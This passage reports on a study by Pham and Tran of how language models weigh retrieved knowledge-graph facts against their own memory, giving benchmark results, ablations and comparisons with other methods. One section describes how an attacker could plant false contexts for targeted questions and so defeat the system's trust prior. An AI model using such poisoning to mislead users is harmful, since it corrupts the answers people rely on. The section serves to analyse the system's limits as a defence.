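Pham and Tran's version of GRACE pairs each question with a correct subgraph and three altered ones: one with an edge missing, one with a false answer, and one with both the true and the false answer. The questions come from an existing set, LC-QuAD 2.0, and the facts come from Wikidata. This version has open answers and always scores them against the real world, unlike the multiple-choice version with five states. The main results cover 675 questions, or 2,700 question-graph pairs.

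One method has the model write down relevant knowledge from its training before it answers. The model reads the question and the supplied facts, then writes up to eight notes, each a triple that confirms a supplied fact, contradicts it, adds to it or links it to the answer. It does this six times, and software counts how often each note appears, on the assumption that facts learned in training recur more often than guesses.

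A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful. The software turns the estimate into one of three phrases: "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly". It deliberately sets the confidence of useful notes higher than their probability of being true. A useful note with a 50% chance of being true gets a confidence of about 67%, while a peripheral one gets 20%.

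Next, the model reads the unedited facts together with these notes and writes an answer in two parts. When the graph contained the false claim that John Steinbeck had received a place in the Alabama Hall of Fame, the model first gave that as the provided information, then gave the Nobel Prize in Literature, prefaced with "as far as I know".

Finally, a trained classifier called the selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The operator states π, the share of contexts expected to be right, and the software adjusts the candidates that come from the context:

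log-odds after = log-odds before + log-odds of π − log-odds of 0.25

The 0.25 is the share in the selector's training data. If the operator sets π to 0.75, the odds of such a candidate rise ninefold. A probability of 30% then becomes 79%, so the system answers instead of abstaining.

The table shows correct-minus-wrong scores with Qwen. USC has the model write several answers and choose the most consistent one.

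| Method | Correct | Edge missing | False answer | Both answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Tran | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |
| USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |

With Llama, the system scored 35.0 overall, compared with 27.5 for the best alternative, the ordinary prompt. With Qwen, its whole advantage over USC comes from the graphs with a false answer, and USC was slightly better on the other three versions. A test with fewer false graphs would therefore show a smaller gap or reverse it.

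Pham and Tran also mixed correct and false graphs in different proportions, setting π to the actual share each time, and compared their system with whichever other method did best at that share. With Qwen, their system led by 25.8 points when a quarter of the graphs were correct and by 11.4 when three quarters were. Its 1.5-point lead when 99% were correct was not statistically significant. With Llama, it led by 11.7 points at one quarter, but its lead at three quarters was not statistically significant.

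Removing the notes lowered the overall score most, by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. When Qwen was given a false graph for a question it could answer alone, it answered correctly only 8.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge, but 67.0% of the time with the notes. Expressing every note with full confidence lowered the score by 7 to 9 points, and removing the selector lowered it by 9 to 10. Declining to answer below the one-half threshold, instead of always answering, raised the score by 5.9 points with Qwen and 4.7 with Llama.

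This method takes about 12 model calls per question, and 5.2 seconds with Qwen instead of 0.07. The network and the selector also had an advantage over the competing methods because they were trained on other questions built in the same way as the test questions. One false answer, "George Washington", appears in 15% of the false graphs, a pattern that a trained component could exploit. Without those cases, the method's lead over the ordinary prompt with Qwen fell only from 22.7 to 20.3 points.

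### Where the prior comes from

The researchers knew the share of correct graphs in these experiments because they had set it, but an operator usually has to guess. Pham and Tran suggest 0.25 for unverified material, 0.5 for mostly reliable material and 0.9 or more for curated material, and leave estimating the share from ordinary traffic to future work. A rough guess may be good enough at the lower end, since Qwen's overall score on GRACE's even mix of four versions stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 for any π from 0.1 to 0.5. But at 0.99, the system scored −63.7 on false graphs, no better than the ordinary prompt.

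A single prior for a whole system can also be too crude. On questions about organizations, such as who runs or owns a company, the Qwen version scored 16.1 points lower than the ordinary prompt when the graph was correct. Such facts change, and the system sometimes used an outdated memory instead of the current graph, as it might with Croatia's currency. A separate prior for each kind of fact could help, but the paper doesn't test this.

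The method also does not help where the model has little useful knowledge. Pham and Tran tested it on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law. Qwen answered 60.5% of them wrongly from memory. The system scored 2.0 at the default prior, while the ordinary prompt scored 11.4. Raising π to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8. The Llama version of this test is not very informative, because the prompt hardly ever produced a yes or no. For private documents or recent events, an operator would do better with a method that follows the context.

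An attacker causes a different problem, because the prior π is an average over all questions and the attacker chooses particular ones. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions a day with true contexts for all but 50, which an attacker has targeted. The operator correctly sets π to 0.995, but the right value for those 50 questions is 0, so the system will trust their false contexts. The attacker can also write text that makes the evidence look better than it is, which breaks the assumption behind the calculation. Pham and Tran state that their system is not a defense against targeted attacks.

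The two-part answer may still help in that case, because it doesn't depend on π. Using it, Qwen reported a conflict for 76.9% of the graphs with a false answer, but also for 12.7% of the correct ones. If one context in 100 were false, about 94% of these warnings would be false alarms. The false answers in GRACE weren't written to persuade, so a planted passage might trigger fewer warnings. Pham and Tran haven't tested whether users would notice a warning or act on it.

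### Learned trust and abstention

Several recent methods try to learn or calculate how far to trust the context in each case. TCR (2026) trains the model's preference between context and memory. CK-PLUG (2026) sets the balance between the two from the model's uncertainty about each word. *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, by Huang and colleagues, has the model weigh the context against its confidence in its own answer. The model either reports this confidence itself or gets it from a fixed rule.

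Pham and Tran ran TCR and CK-PLUG on GRACE and on 10,942 ClashEval cases, 89% of which had an altered document. They wrote down their hypotheses before the ClashEval run. These are the correct-minus-wrong scores with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | GRACE, correct | GRACE, false answer | GRACE overall | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.7 | −19.1 | 27.5 | −40.2 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.3 | −41.3 | 11.4 | −41.3 |
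| TCR | 56.7 | −41.5 | 17.0 | −54.7 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | 15.0 | −50.4 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 | 10.1 | −32.8 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −9.5 |
| Pham and Tran | 57.6 | −4.1 | 35.0 | −29.1 |

Neither TCR nor CK-PLUG beat the ordinary prompt overall. The TCR result may be too low because Pham and Tran had to train it themselves, as its developers had released no trained model. They also had to fix three faults in the code and create part of the training data with a different model.

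On ClashEval, every method scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have scored higher than all of them. GenRead came closest to zero by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of the questions. That approach works when nearly nine in ten documents are false, but on the unaltered documents it scored 53.9 points lower than Pham and Tran's system. With Qwen, their system scored −22.5, about the same as Astute RAG (−22.2) and far above the ordinary prompt (−53.9).

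The ClashEval results also show that learned judgments of trust can transfer poorly. The selector was trained on graph facts, and on ClashEval's passages with Llama it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. A threshold of one half works only if the probabilities are accurate. An earlier version had already failed on new types of question. On Mintaka, a set with many comparisons and counts, the model's own conclusions scored 44.2 with Qwen, but the selector replaced so many of them that the system scored 26.4.

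Another approach is to choose one source per question. Pham and Tran tested, on the multiple-choice version of GRACE, a classifier that sends each question either to the model's memory or to the retrieved facts. When the graph held a false answer, the classifier raised the share of true answers from 16.8% to 55.5%. When the graph was correct, it lowered the share from 68.5% to 59.5%, because it sent some questions to the model's memory when the graph would have helped.

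A system that judges sources poorly could in principle compensate by answering only when it is very likely to be right. On unaltered ClashEval documents, Qwen with the selector could answer 93% of the questions while keeping errors among its answers to 5%. When 10% of the documents were altered, it could answer only 16% at the same error rate. The selector's probabilities didn't separate right answers from wrong ones on altered documents, so a higher threshold removed right answers along with wrong ones.

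Some errors would pass any check that relies on the model's own consistency. In all six runs, the model named John Maynard Smith as Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser. The adviser was Niko Tinbergen, and only a source outside the model could have corrected the error.
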